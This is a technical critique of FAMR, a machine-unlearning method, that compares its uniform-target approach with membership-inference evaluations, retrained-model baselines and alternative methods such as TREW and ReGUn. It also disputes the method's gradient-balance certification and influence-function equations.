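For example, networks trained without either photo might give "cat" a probability of 0.95 for a typical cat photo and 0.2 for a strange one. If an unlearned network gives 0.6 for both, that is suspiciously low for the first and suspiciously high for the second, which a single threshold for all images would miss.

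Hayes and colleagues trained 256 copies of ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on random halves of CIFAR-10. They had each copy unlearn 40 different sets of 200 images from one class, which gave 10,240 unlearned networks for each method. Before unlearning, the population test and U-LiRA were both right more than 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After unlearning with the two best methods, the population test's accuracy fell below 55%, but U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times larger. For instance, if the population test were right 54% of the time, U-LiRA would be right about 58% to 62% of the time.

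Averages also hid harm to individual images. Every method made some of the forgotten images easier to identify than before. Several methods also made retained images easier to identify, and one did so for nearly 70% of the retained images examined.

The language-model results were worse. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2, a Google model, on invented private facts, false answers and random strings, then tried to make it forget them. U-LiRA's accuracy never fell below 80% except on the random strings. For those, one method worked best after two epochs. Further unlearning made the strings identifiable again because the model's loss on them had become abnormally high. Any method that keeps pushing predictions away from their original values could have this problem, and FAMR has no step that checks for it.

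Hayes and colleagues found that the simpler tests ranked the methods in a similar order to the more complex ones, and *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025) relies on this to justify using simpler tests to compare methods with each other. A simpler test could therefore have shown roughly where FAMR stands among its competitors, but not how much information its networks leak.

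Later work mostly supports the case for per-example tests. In *Learning with Unlearning*, Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang (2026) ran U-LiRA and an aggregate test on 54 combinations of method and setting for CIFAR-100. The aggregate test gave a lower score in 53 of them, typically by about 20 points. Part of that gap arises because the two scores measure different things. The U-LiRA score is an AUC, the chance that the test ranks a random forgotten image above a random unseen one, while the aggregate score is an accuracy, which is usually lower for the same test. Another of their results avoids this problem by comparing AUCs before and after unlearning. Unlearning individual CIFAR-10 images from a ResNet-18 lowered the AUC from 80.1 to 77.7. Forgetting single images is one of the uses that Sanga and colleagues propose for FAMR but didn't test.

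Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, argue that even U-LiRA understates the risk when the forget set is a random sample, because networks memorise most images only weakly. They mixed strongly memorised images into the forget set and tested only those. In one experiment, they used SCRUB, a leading unlearning method, to remove images from a vision transformer. With false alarms held to 1%, a population test caught 1.0% of the memorised images, no better than chance, and their per-example test caught 10.9%. They did not test the forgetting of whole classes, which is FAMR's only experiment, because membership inference does not suit that task.

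Other recent evaluations compare unlearned networks with retrained ones directly. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) compares 100 unlearned networks with 100 retrained ones, image by image, and reports the 95th percentile of the differences because an average could hide a few large ones. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) studies the forgetting of whole classes, including on CIFAR-100 and with ViT-Tiny, and in its main setting uses ten retrained networks to measure how much retraining varies by chance. An equivalent reference for FAMR's smallest CIFAR-100 network would require ten fine-tuning runs of 50 epochs each, all without the chosen class.

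## Would a model that never saw the data predict uniformly?

A model retrained without the forgotten images usually would not predict uniformly on them. It applies what it learned from the retain set, as it would to any new photograph, so its predictions depend on what the retain set still contains.

When the forget set is a random sample, the retain set still holds many similar images with the same labels. In *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026) trained networks from scratch without a random share of the training images, then measured accuracy on the omitted images and on the test set. Swin-T is a small vision transformer, and Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes.

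| Network and dataset | Share left out | Accuracy on left-out images (%) | Accuracy on test images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 90.9 | 90.3 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1% | 75.2 | 75.3 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 50% | 65.8 | 65.8 |
| Swin-T, Tiny-ImageNet | 1% | 61.5 | 60.9 |
| Swin-T, Tiny-ImageNet | 50% | 48.3 | 48.0 |

The original networks classified nearly all the images in the forget set correctly because they had trained on them. On CIFAR-10, matching the retrained model therefore means lowering accuracy on the forget set from 100% to about 94%. A network with exactly uniform predictions would guess correctly 10% of the time.

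When the forget set is a whole class, the retrained model's accuracy on it is zero, because no training image carried that label. Its predictions are still far from uniform. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, retrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without automobiles and found that the model labelled most automobiles as trucks.

Removing only part of a class has a much smaller effect. Mirlach and colleagues retrained networks without half the training images of one CIFAR-10 class, and the networks still classified 90.6% of the missing images correctly, averaged over the ten classes.

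### A test based on the nearest class

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues turned the preference for trucks into a test, the class membership inference attack. The attacker receives a network and the name of a class, and has to decide whether the network never trained on that class or trained on it and then unlearned it. For automobiles, the test works like this:

1. Retrain three networks without automobiles.
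2. Pick a remaining class, such as trucks. Using only the truck logit, fit a simple classifier that separates test images of trucks from test images of the other remaining classes.
3. Apply this classifier to test images of automobiles, and record the percentage that it puts on the truck side.
4. Repeat for every remaining class. The one with the highest average percentage is the nearest neighbour.
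5. Fit the same kind of classifier to the unlearned network's logits for that neighbour, and compare the percentages.

The retrained networks scored 90.1 for automobiles and trucks. An unlearned network should match that figure, so a higher score is better only up to 90.1. On CIFAR-100, the forgotten class was beavers and the nearest neighbour was shrews.

| Method | Automobile to truck | Beaver to shrew |
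|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 90.1 | 74.9 |
| Similarity-weighted target | 83.6 | 71.4 |
| Further training on the retain set | 76.7 | 56.8 |
| Random labels | 35.2 | 11.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 17.1 | 14.4 |
| SCRUB | 9.7 | 7.5 |
| SalUn (random labels, selected weights only) | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Most of these methods look successful on the usual measure, accuracy on the forgotten class. In the same paper's main CIFAR-10 comparison, all of them except gradient ascent cut it to zero. The test also works for an attacker without the original training data. With a single network retrained on separate images, the retrained score was 83.1 and the score for random labels was 26.1.

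Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues did not test a uniform target, but they did test random labels, which come closest to one. For a single random label y, the gradient at the logits is p − e_y, where e_y is 1 for class y and 0 elsewhere. Averaged over labels drawn evenly from all C classes, this becomes p − u, which is the gradient of FAMR's forgetting loss. Fine-tuning on freshly drawn random labels is therefore a noisy version of training toward the uniform target. The match is looser if the labels exclude the true class, or if each image keeps one random label that the network can memorise. The score of 35.2 therefore suggests how FAMR might score but does not measure it directly.

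An exactly uniform prediction would probably score close to zero. On a photograph of a truck, the truck logit is well above the others, whereas in a uniform prediction all ten logits are equal.

But the predictions of FAMR's published networks were far from uniform, so they might be closer to those of a model that never saw the data. When a prediction starts out confident, the gradient p − u raises all the wrong classes' logits by almost the same amount, so their order may survive early training. If training stops before the predictions become uniform, the network could keep some of its original preference for trucks. Sanga and colleagues did not report which classes their networks chose in place of the forgotten one.

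### Weighting the target by similarity

The method with the best scores in the table is Tilted REWeighting (TREW), which Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues designed to imitate the retrained model. It starts from the original network's prediction for an automobile, sets the automobile probability to zero, and rescales the rest to sum to one. This gives a distribution p̃. It then tilts p̃ toward similar classes:

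q(y) = p̃(y) exp(β s_y) / Σ_j p̃(j) exp(β s_j)

The similarity s_y measures how close the last-layer weights for class y are to those for the forgotten class, and β sets the strength of the tilt. Training moves the network's outputs toward q on the forget set and toward the ordinary labels on the retain set.

Rescaling alone is not enough because the original network learned to tell automobiles from trucks, so it gives trucks less probability than a network that never had to separate the two. The score for automobiles was 47.2 at β = 0, 82.1 at β = 10 and 98.6 at β = 20. With β = 0, the target is very close to that of Tang and colleagues, except that the correct class gets zero instead of 1/C.

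The score of 98.6 is more than eight points above the retrained model's. The paper treats this as stronger protection, but it could also reveal that the network has undergone unlearning. Accuracy on the retained classes fell from 94.3% at β = 10 to 77.7% at the setting that produced the 98.6.

The tilt at β = 10 is small. If rescaling alone gave trucks a probability of 0.60, the tilt would raise it to roughly 0.68. The score may rise so steeply because it counts images on one side of a threshold, and a small shift can move many images across it.

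TREW narrows the gap but does not close it. A per-example membership test still distinguished its networks from retrained ones 71% of the time, compared with 97% for random labels and 50% for guessing. These figures are rough because the test used only three unlearned and three retrained networks.

### How flat predictions give the data away

An unusually flat prediction can reveal that a model was made to forget an image. *Boundary Unlearning* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) plots the entropy of a small CIFAR-10 network's predictions before and after unlearning a class. The original network had low entropy on the forgotten class, as it did on all its training data. A network retrained without that class had clearly higher entropy. Unlearning with random labels pushed entropy well above the retrained level, which makes the forgotten images conspicuous. Chen and colleagues call this the Streisand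 effect, where trying to hide something draws attention to it.

An attacker would not need hundreds of reference networks to exploit this. If a ten-class network normally gives clear photographs a top probability above 0.9, a clear photograph with a top probability of 0.12 stands out.

Mirlach and colleagues report figures that show how large the effect can be. One of the methods they tested, Bad Teacher, trains the network to copy an "incompetent" teacher on the forget set and the original network on retained data. In the original design the incompetent teacher is a randomly initialised network, whose predictions are usually close to uniform. These are the results for Swin-T on Tiny-ImageNet with 1% of the images forgotten:

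| Measure | Original | Retrained | Bad Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on forgotten images (%) | 100.0 | 61.5 | 63.7 |
| Accuracy on test images (%) | 61.2 | 60.9 | 60.6 |
| Membership test (AUC) | 87.8 | 49.8 | 25.0 |

Bad Teacher almost matched the retrained model's accuracy but not its result on the membership test. This test divides the probability that a network gives the correct class by the average from four networks that never trained on the image. Bad Teacher's AUC was 25, where guessing gives 50, so forgotten images usually had lower ratios than unseen images. An attacker who reversed the rule would get an AUC of 75. The network often still ranked the correct class first but gave it too little probability.

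An unlearning method can avoid this exposure. On CIFAR-10 with 1% forgotten, Bad Teacher had an AUC of 49.9, almost exactly the retrained model's, although it still classified 99.6% of the forgotten images correctly.

Chen and colleagues tried to avoid excess uncertainty by giving each forgotten image a plausible wrong label. Their main method, Boundary Shrink, alters the image's pixels in the direction that increases the original network's loss. It then fine-tunes on the unaltered image, using the class the original network assigns to the altered image as the label. Accuracy on the forgotten class fell from 99.9% to 5.9%, while accuracy on the retained training data stayed above 99%. Boundary Shrink's output entropies were also closer to the retrained network's than those from random labels.

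Yet when Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues later applied their class test to Boundary Unlearning, it scored only 21.5 for automobiles and trucks, lower than random labels. A network can apparently have about the right amount of uncertainty and still favour the wrong classes, possibly because the easiest class to reach by altering pixels is not always the one a retrained network would choose.

### Using unseen images as the reference

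Mirlach and colleagues propose Reference-Guided Unlearning (ReGUn), which takes its target from held-out images that the network never trained on. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of images from the forget set.
2. Draw the same number of held-out images, with the same mix of classes.
3. Run the original network on the held-out images and average its predictions into a single distribution.
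4. Train every forgotten image in the batch toward that distribution, while training on retained images with the ordinary loss.

They judged each method by its average gap from the retrained model on four measures: accuracy on retained, forgotten and test images, and the membership AUC. ReGUn had the smallest gap in four of the six main settings. With 10% of Tiny-ImageNet forgotten, its gap was 3.1 points, compared with 5.9 for the next best method. Its test accuracy there was still well below the retrained model's, at 52.7% compared with 59.3%. With 10% of CIFAR-10 forgotten, ReGUn's gap was 2.0 points and the best method's was 1.5.

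For randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images, the target Mirlach and colleagues use is very close to uniform, although they stress that it is not uniform. A batch of 128 random images contains about 13 from each class, and the held-out batch has the same mix. Averaging 128 mostly confident and correct predictions therefore gives each class a probability of roughly 0.1, typically within about 0.03. Every image in the batch gets this target, whatever its class. Individual Tiny-ImageNet batches are less even, but over many batches the average target is again nearly uniform, with slightly more weight on the image's own class.

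So these experiments are probably best read as a test of a nearly uniform target combined with retained data. Two of the paper's other findings fit this reading. Drawing held-out images at random, without matching their classes, made little difference in most settings. Cutting the held-out set to a handful of images, a thousandth of its size, also had little effect on CIFAR-10, although it did considerable damage on Tiny-ImageNet when half the data had to be unlearned.

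This is encouraging for the uniform target in one respect. With 10% of CIFAR-10 forgotten, ReGUn's network still classified 96.7% of the forgotten images correctly, and the membership AUC fell from 59.5 to 51.0. The loss on retained images presumably kept the predictions from becoming flat, because the network still had to classify similar retained images confidently and correctly. FAMR has an anchor but no loss on retained images.

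ReGUn also had the exposure problem. With 1% of Tiny-ImageNet forgotten, a simpler membership test based on the loss had an AUC of 40.5, so forgotten images again looked less like training data than unseen images did.

To forget whole classes, Mirlach and colleagues drew held-out images from all classes, which on CIFAR-10 makes the target nearly uniform again. Accuracy on the forgotten class fell to 3.4%, and the membership AUC was 50.0. But this AUC compares forgotten automobiles with unseen automobiles, so it would not detect a network that gave flat predictions for every automobile, whereas the class test would. SalUn came closest to retraining in this experiment, with an average gap of 0.8 points against ReGUn's 1.7. In separate experiments by Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, SalUn had the lowest class-test score of all the methods for automobiles.

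### A uniform probability for one token

A uniform target looks even less like retraining in a language model, where it would give every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands the same probability. *Unilogit* (Vasilev, Herold and colleagues, 2025) applies the uniform value only to the target token, the one that comes next in the forgotten text, and leaves every other token's logit unchanged. Tang and colleagues made the same adjustment for image classes.

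Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "London" 0.05 at some point in an article from the forget set. With a vocabulary of 32,000, the new target gives "Paris" about 0.00003 and "London" about 0.5. The reasoning is that a retrained model should give the other tokens mostly the same relative probabilities as the current model does, because the forget set is small and resembles the rest of the data.

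Unilogit differs from the earlier method by recomputing the target from the current model at every step, instead of fixing it at the start, and by minimising KL(p ‖ p̃), where p is the model's prediction and p̃ the adjusted target. The loss is zero when the target token's probability is 1/V, where V is the vocabulary size, whatever the other probabilities are. When retained text is available, a second term keeps predictions on it close to the original model's.

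Vasilev and colleagues tested Unilogit on Llama 2 7B with BBC news articles. It gave a better trade-off between forgetting and retained performance than the other methods, including ME+GD, which pushes the whole distribution toward uniform on the forget set and trains normally on retained text. At similar levels of retained performance, the model trained with ME+GD forgot noticeably less.

This is the most direct comparison here between a fully uniform target and a partly uniform one, but the two methods also use different losses on retained text, so the target may not explain the whole difference. Unilogit also had the best trade-off on a second benchmark, about famous people, where it had no retained text to train on. That benchmark has no retrained model for comparison.

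Setting the target token's probability to 1/V is hard to defend as an imitation of retraining. Vasilev and colleagues argue that this value represents complete uncertainty and that nobody knows the token's true probability after unlearning. But in many cases ordinary knowledge of the language is a good guide to that probability. If a forgotten article contains the words "the United States", a retrained model will still give "States" a high probability after "the United" in many contexts, so 0.00003 would be far too low. Randomly chosen photographs raise the same problem, because a retrained classifier can still recognise most of them.

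### The case for the uniform target

The uniform target is easy to use when other data is unavailable. TREW and ReGUn both train on the retain set, and ReGUn also needs held-out images from a similar source. A company that has lost its training data, or that bought a trained model without it, could not use either method as published, but it could still run FAMR. The uniform target also does not depend on the original network's predictions on the forgotten images, which may carry some of the information the company wants to remove.

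A uniform prediction also suits aims other than matching a retrained model. Chen and colleagues' second dataset consists of photographs of ten celebrities. A network retrained without one of them could only match that person's photographs to the other nine, perhaps with high confidence. A uniform prediction singles out nobody, which is better for test-time privacy.

A skin-disease classifier retrained without melanoma images would have to assign every melanoma to one of the remaining conditions, and the most similar one might be a harmless mole. A flat prediction would at least show a doctor that the network has no useful answer.

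For these purposes, the unlearned model is meant to differ from the retrained one, and it may do no harm if someone can detect the difference. If a company has announced that its classifier no longer covers automobiles, uniform predictions on automobiles reveal nothing new. But if the forgotten class is one person's face, a stranger could infer from uniform predictions on that face that the company once held the person's photographs.

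## Does the balance of gradients show that no influence remains?

Sanga and colleagues base the claim of certification on this argument:

1. The forgetting loss is smooth and the anchor is strongly convex, so the anchored objective J is strongly convex near θ0.
2. Gradient descent therefore converges to a unique local minimum θ*.
3. The gradient of J is zero there, so ∇L_forget(θ*) + λ(θ* − θ0) = 0.
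4. The two gradients balance exactly, "ensuring no residual influence remains".

Step 3 is true at any minimum of a smooth function. Steps 1 and 2 need a larger λ than the paper requires, and step 4 would not follow even if they held.

### How strong must the anchor be?

J is strongly convex with constant m if it curves upward by at least m in every direction, so the anchor's curvature of λ has to outweigh any downward curvature in the forgetting loss. Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2018), in *Stochastic model-based minimization of weakly convex functions*, call a function ρ-weakly convex if adding (ρ/2)||x||² makes it convex, which means its downward curvature never exceeds ρ. If the forgetting loss is ρ-weakly convex and λ > ρ, J is strongly convex with m = λ − ρ. A limit on how quickly the loss's gradient can change guarantees that some ρ exists, but not that it is smaller than λ.

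FAMR's loss is convex in the logits, so any downward curvature comes from the way the network computes them. Two weights are enough to produce it. Suppose the logit for the image to forget is the product ab, as in a network with two layers of one unit each, and a = b = 2 at the start. The logit is then 4 and the probability of the correct class is 0.982, as in the one-weight example. But the loss has a curvature of −0.48 in the direction that raises one weight and lowers the other. With λ = 0.1, the gradients balance at three different points:

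| a | b | Probability of the correct class | Type of point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.65 | Saddle |
| 1.77 | 0.23 | 0.60 | Minimum |
| 0.23 | 1.77 | 0.60 | Minimum |

Gradient descent ends at the saddle if the weights start exactly equal, and at one of the two minima if they start slightly unequal. So the optimum is not unique, and balanced gradients do not even show that descent has found a minimum.

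The downward curvature in this example never exceeds 0.5, so any λ above 0.5 guarantees a single optimum. But with λ = 0.6, the probability at that optimum is still 0.84. Because the forgetting loss is a sum, 500 copies of the image would raise the threshold for λ to 250.

In *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, Park and Kim (2022) studied the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of a loss's second derivatives. A negative eigenvalue indicates a direction of downward curvature. Vision Transformers trained from scratch had many negative eigenvalues and ResNets only a few, though larger datasets suppressed them early in training. Pretraining on ImageNet may have had a similar effect on FAMR's networks. But Park and Kim measured the ordinary training loss, and the uniform-target loss on one class could curve quite differently. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue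 Density* (2019) found that large negative eigenvalues disappeared within 400 training steps on CIFAR-10, but it also reports notable negative curvature late in training.

*SoK* (2026), a survey, calls non-convexity a key barrier to certified unlearning. Zhang and colleagues also add a constant λ to the curvature, but their analysis includes the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which shows explicitly how much downward curvature λ has to offset.

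FAMR's convergence theorem has a related gap. For an m-strongly convex objective, a sufficiently small gradient step multiplies the distance to the optimum by at most 1 − ηm. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) also uses this standard result. The factor 1 − ηλ that Sanga and colleagues give is therefore justified if the forgetting loss is convex. If the loss is only ρ-weakly convex, the guaranteed factor is 1 − η(λ − ρ), and contraction is no longer guaranteed once ρ reaches λ.

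### Any smooth loss can balance the anchor

The one-weight example has none of these problems because its loss is convex and its optimum is unique. With λ = 0.1, the gradients balance exactly, but the classifier still gives the correct class a probability of 78%.

The balance condition also holds if another loss replaces the uniform-target loss. These are the optima for the same image, the same anchor and the same starting weight of 4:

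| Loss on the image | Weight at balance | Probability of the correct class | Remaining gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform target | 1.24 | 0.78 | 0.276 |
| Cross-entropy with the wrong label | −0.29 | 0.43 | 0.429 |
| Cross-entropy with the correct label | 4.15 | 0.985 | 0.015 |

Training on a random label would produce one of the last two rows. In the last row, the model has trained further on the image it was supposed to forget, and its confidence has risen from 0.982 to 0.985. The gradients balance in this case too, so their balance does not certify forgetting.

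Rearranging the balance condition gives the size of the gradient that remains:

||∇L_forget(θ*)|| = λ ||θ* − θ0||

So a forget gradient remains whenever the weights have moved.

In optimisation theory, minimising a loss plus a squared-distance penalty is called a proximal step. Davis and Drusvyatskiy give the corresponding relation between distance and gradient for weakly convex functions. *A Proximal Descent Method for Minimizing Weakly Convex Optimization* (2025) adds that, if the penalty is strong enough, the step leaves the weights unchanged exactly when they were already at a stationary point of the loss. These results apply to many kinds of loss and are not specific to forgetting.

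Proximal algorithms usually take many such steps, moving the anchor to the latest weights each time. In the one-weight example, three steps with λ = 0.1 bring the probability of the correct class to 78%, 59% and 53%. The gradients balance exactly after each step, so their balance cannot show how much the model has forgotten. FAMR takes only the first of these steps, because its anchor stays at θ0.

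The original model is also a counterexample. If its training reached an optimum, the gradient of the training loss on the forget set exactly cancels the combined gradient from the retain set and any weight penalty. The forget set influences the weights through this balance, because without its gradient the others would not cancel and the weights would move. A balance that includes the forget set's gradient is therefore no evidence that the forget set has stopped affecting the weights.

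Sanga and colleagues also make a more cautious claim, that influence is removed "up to optimization tolerance". This qualification allows for descent stopping slightly short of θ*, but not for any influence that remains at θ* itself.

### What a small gradient can certify

A small gradient can show that training is nearly finished. If J is strongly convex with constant m, then for any weights θ

(∇J(θ) − ∇J(θ*)) · (θ − θ*) ≥ m ||θ − θ*||²

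The gradient at θ* is zero, and a dot product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths. Dividing by the distance gives

||θ − θ*|| ≤ ||∇J(θ)|| / m

Suppose descent in the one-weight example stops at a weight of 1.5. The gradient of J there is 0.068 and m is at least 0.1, so the optimum must be within 0.68 of that weight. The actual distance is 0.26. Anyone with the forget set, the original weights, λ and a valid value for m could run this check. But it would only establish that the weights are close to those of a model whose confidence is 78%.

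The certificate of Guo and colleagues uses the same inequality with a different function. Let F(w) be the training loss on the retain set, including the penalty on large weights. For a linear model with a convex loss, F is strongly convex and its only minimum is the retrained model w*. Hence

||w − w*|| ≤ ||∇F(w)|| / m

The numerator is the gradient residual. If the penalty has strength r per example, m is at least r times the number of retained examples. A small residual therefore bounds the distance to the retrained model, whereas a small ∇J bounds only the distance to FAMR's own optimum.

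Because even a tiny difference in the weights can give an example away, Guo and colleagues also add noise to the training objective. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022), in *Hard to Forget*, summarise the procedure. Training minimises the loss plus b·w, where b is a random vector whose entries come from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The reason this works is as follows:

1. Retraining with noise b gives weights at which ∇F(w) = −b.
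2. Unlearning is inexact and leaves a small residual e in the gradient of the noisy objective, so ∇F(w) + b = e.
3. Rearranging gives ∇F(w) = −(b − e). These are exactly the weights that retraining would have produced if the noise had been b − e.
4. Strong convexity pairs each noise vector with one set of weights, so an inspector who has the weights has to judge whether the noise was an ordinary draw or a slightly shifted one. If e is short compared with s, the two are almost equally plausible.

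The (ε, δ) guarantee holds as long as the length of e is at most

s ε / √(2 ln(3/(2δ)))

With δ = 0.00001, the residual can be about a fifth of s for ε = 1, but only about a fiftieth for ε = 0.1. Adding more noise allows a larger residual but moves the trained model further from the best fit to the data.

The unlearning step itself multiplies the gradient on the deleted examples by the inverse of the Hessian. The algorithm then updates a running upper bound on the residual, adding

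γ ||X|| ||Δ|| ||XΔ||

for each deletion. Here X is the matrix of retained examples' features, Δ is the change in the weights, and γ limits how quickly the second derivative of the loss can vary. If the total exceeds the permitted residual, the algorithm retrains from scratch. FAMR has no comparable quantity to signal that unlearning has failed.

### The same balance with different residuals

No retained image appears in J, so once θ0, the forget set and λ are fixed, the retain set has no effect on θ*. But different retain sets can produce the same original model θ0 and still produce different retrained models.

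In the one-weight example, suppose the original training minimised the cross-entropy on the image plus a retain-set loss F. For the optimum to be at 4, F must have a slope of 0.018 there to cancel the slope of the image's loss. The table compares two quadratic retain-set losses that meet this condition.

| | Curvature of F is 0.1 | Curvature of F is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained weight w* | 3.82 | 2.20 |
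| Gradient residual at the original weight, 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Gradient residual at FAMR's optimum, 1.24 | 0.258 | 0.010 |
| Distance from the original weight to w* | 0.18 | 1.80 |
| Distance from FAMR's optimum to w* | 2.58 | 0.96 |

FAMR makes the residual about 14 times larger than the original model's in the first case but improves on the original model in the second, even though the balance of gradients is identical in both. Someone with the retain set could tell the cases apart by computing the residual, but FAMR does not compute it and is not designed to reduce it.

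For large networks, even a zero residual may not show whether influence remains. Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025), in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, consider models with enough weights to fit all the training data perfectly. Such a model minimises the loss on the retain set, so its residual is zero before any unlearning. For example, suppose a linear model with two weights is trained on a retained example with features (1, 0) and a forgotten one with features (0, 1), both with target 1. The weights (1, 1) fit both perfectly, so the retain-set gradient is zero, but the second weight still encodes the forgotten example.

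Guo and colleagues avoid this problem because their weight penalty makes the minimum unique. Block and colleagues instead define the unlearned model as the simplest one that fits the retain set. If simplicity means small weights, the unlearned model in the example is (1, 0). They also prove that a one-step update built from training-loss gradients and random noise only adds noise to a perfectly fitted model.

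This result does not apply to FAMR, whose loss has a large gradient when the model is confident. FAMR can therefore move the weights of a perfectly fitted network, which is an advantage over those methods. But it moves them toward uniform predictions, and nothing directs them toward the simplest fit to the retain set. Block and colleagues' method also limits drift, but it does so by restricting weight changes to directions that leave predictions on retained examples roughly unchanged. Finding those directions requires some of the retained data.

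### Could a training record settle the matter?

Since final weights cannot prove unlearning, a company might offer a record of how it produced them, listing the weights at each stage of training and the batch of data behind each update. Thudi and colleagues show that the company could forge this record by replacing each batch that contains a forgotten image with one that lacks it but produces almost the same gradient. The record would then describe plausible training on the retain set, even though it ends at the original, unchanged weights.

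Later work suggests forgery is harder than it sounds. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) finds that existing forgeries do not match the original gradients closely enough to escape detection. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) shows that, under certain assumptions about the data, random sampling is extremely unlikely to find a suitable substitute, although a forger could still engineer one. These results make careful auditing of a training record look more promising. They don't support FAMR's argument, which relies on a property of the final weights and includes no record of training on the retain set.

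### Measuring the remaining information directly

Becker and Liebig (2022), in *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty*, tried to measure how much information a model's weights still hold about the forget set. They use an approximation to Fisher information:

I(θ) = average over the forget set of ||∇ ln p_y||²

Here p_y is the probability of the correct class, and the gradient is with respect to the weights. Becker and Liebig's "efficacy" score is 1/I(θ), and lower scores are meant to indicate better forgetting. A well-fitted model has small gradients on its training data and therefore a high score. They also derive an upper bound on the score, 1/||∇L||², where L is the average cross-entropy on the forget set. The bound takes less compute because it requires one gradient for the whole set instead of one per image.

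In the one-weight example, the original model scores about 3,100, FAMR's model with λ = 0.1 scores 20, and an exactly uniform prediction scores 4. The score therefore reflects progress that gradient balance does not. But a model that gives the correct class a probability of 0.01 scores 1.02, better than the uniform prediction, even though its confident wrong answer reveals the label. The score also depends on the scale of the weights, as drift does, so rescaling a ReLU network's layers can change the score without changing any prediction.

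Becker and Liebig tested two hypotheses: that forgetting always lowers the score, and that a lower score always means a less successful membership attack. They trained small networks on 100 images per class from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and from CIFAR-10. For each dataset they used 20 random starting points and removed between 1% and 100% of one class. They compared retraining with two unlearning methods. Amnesiac Unlearning subtracts every recorded weight update that involved a forgotten image, and Fisher Forgetting adds noise to the weights.

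They rejected both hypotheses. With Amnesiac Unlearning, the score fell at first but then rose as they removed more of the class, and attacks were more successful when the score was lower. They think this happened because the method moves the network back toward its untrained state. On MNIST, removing the whole class this way cut accuracy on the remaining training images from 100% to 13%. An untrained network contains nothing from the data, so a reliable measure of remaining information should not get worse as a network approaches that state.

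Fisher Forgetting lowered the score slightly, but on MNIST the network still classified every forgotten image correctly. For single images, the score was too unstable to be very useful. It ranged from 10⁻⁷ to 10¹³ across the original networks, and forgetting barely changed it.

The results for retraining were more encouraging. The score fell steadily as more of the class was removed, and lower scores were associated with weaker attacks. Becker and Liebig conclude that the score may suit methods that move a network toward the retrained model. Someone would first have to show that FAMR does this. Becker and Liebig also expect that even a retrained model would not usually score zero, and acknowledge that the ideal value is hard to determine. Without a retrained model for comparison, an auditor would not know what score to require.

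## How close does the method come to a retrained model?

Sanga and colleagues also argue directly that FAMR's solution lies near the retrained model, and that the distance shrinks to zero as λ does. Their argument, in equations 7 to 10, starts from influence functions, which estimate how a model's weights would change if a training example counted for slightly more or less.

### The removal step

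Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the tool to wide attention in machine learning. To apply it to a forget set, let L be the training loss summed over all the data and ℓ the loss on one example. Then give the forget set less weight:

L(θ) − ε Σ ℓ(θ), summed over the forget set

1. The minimum is θ0 when ε = 0 and the retrained model w* when ε = 1.
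2. At the minimum for any ε, the gradient is zero, so ∇L = ε Σ∇ℓ.
3. If ε rises slightly from zero, the weights move by a small amount Δ, and ∇L changes from zero to about HΔ, where H is the Hessian of L at θ0. Hence HΔ ≈ ε Σ∇ℓ(θ0).
4. Multiplying by the inverse of H and extrapolating to ε = 1 gives

w* ≈ θ0 + H⁻¹ Σ∇ℓ(θ0)

The plus sign is expected because a gradient points in the direction that increases a loss, and a model that never trained on the forget set should usually fit it worse. Koh and Liang describe H as the "resistance" of the other training examples. The weights move furthest in directions that barely raise the loss on those examples.

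For example, the average of 1, 2 and 9 is 4, which is also the value of θ that minimises the sum of ½(θ − x)² over the three numbers. To remove the 9, the method uses its gradient, 4 − 9 = −5, and the curvature of the full sum, H = 3. The removal step gives 4 − 5/3 = 2.33, but the average of 1 and 2 is 1.5. Using the curvature of only the retained numbers, which is 2, gives 4 − 5/2 = 1.5. This is a Newton step on the retain-set loss, and it is exact whenever that loss is quadratic. Guo and colleagues use it in their certificate.

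### Equation 7 has the wrong sign

Sanga and colleagues write the step with a minus:

w* ≈ θ0 − H⁻¹ Σ∇ℓ(θ0)

For the three numbers, this gives 5.67, which is closer to the 9 than the original average is. It estimates the average with the 9 counted twice (the average of 1, 2, 9 and 9 is 5.25). Applying equation 7 to a classifier would make the model fit the forget set better.

The sign error may come from Koh and Liang's basic formula, which has a minus sign because it describes giving an example more weight. They then treat removal as a negative change in weight, which makes the sign positive. Guo and colleagues, whom Sanga and colleagues cite for this approach, also use a plus sign. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues, 2021) derives an update for replacing some training examples with others, and that update also has a plus sign when the set of replacements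 is empty.

### Equation 8 describes a different objective

The next equation is supposed to describe FAMR's own solution:

(H + λI)(θ* − θ0) = −Σ∇ℓ(θ0)

Here I is the identity matrix. But gradient balance leads somewhere else. Expanding the gradient of the forgetting loss around θ0 gives

(H_u + λI)(θ* − θ0) ≈ −∇L_forget(θ0)

where H_u is the Hessian of the uniform-target loss on the forget set. Equation 8 therefore replaces both the gradient and the curvature of FAMR's loss with those of the original training loss.

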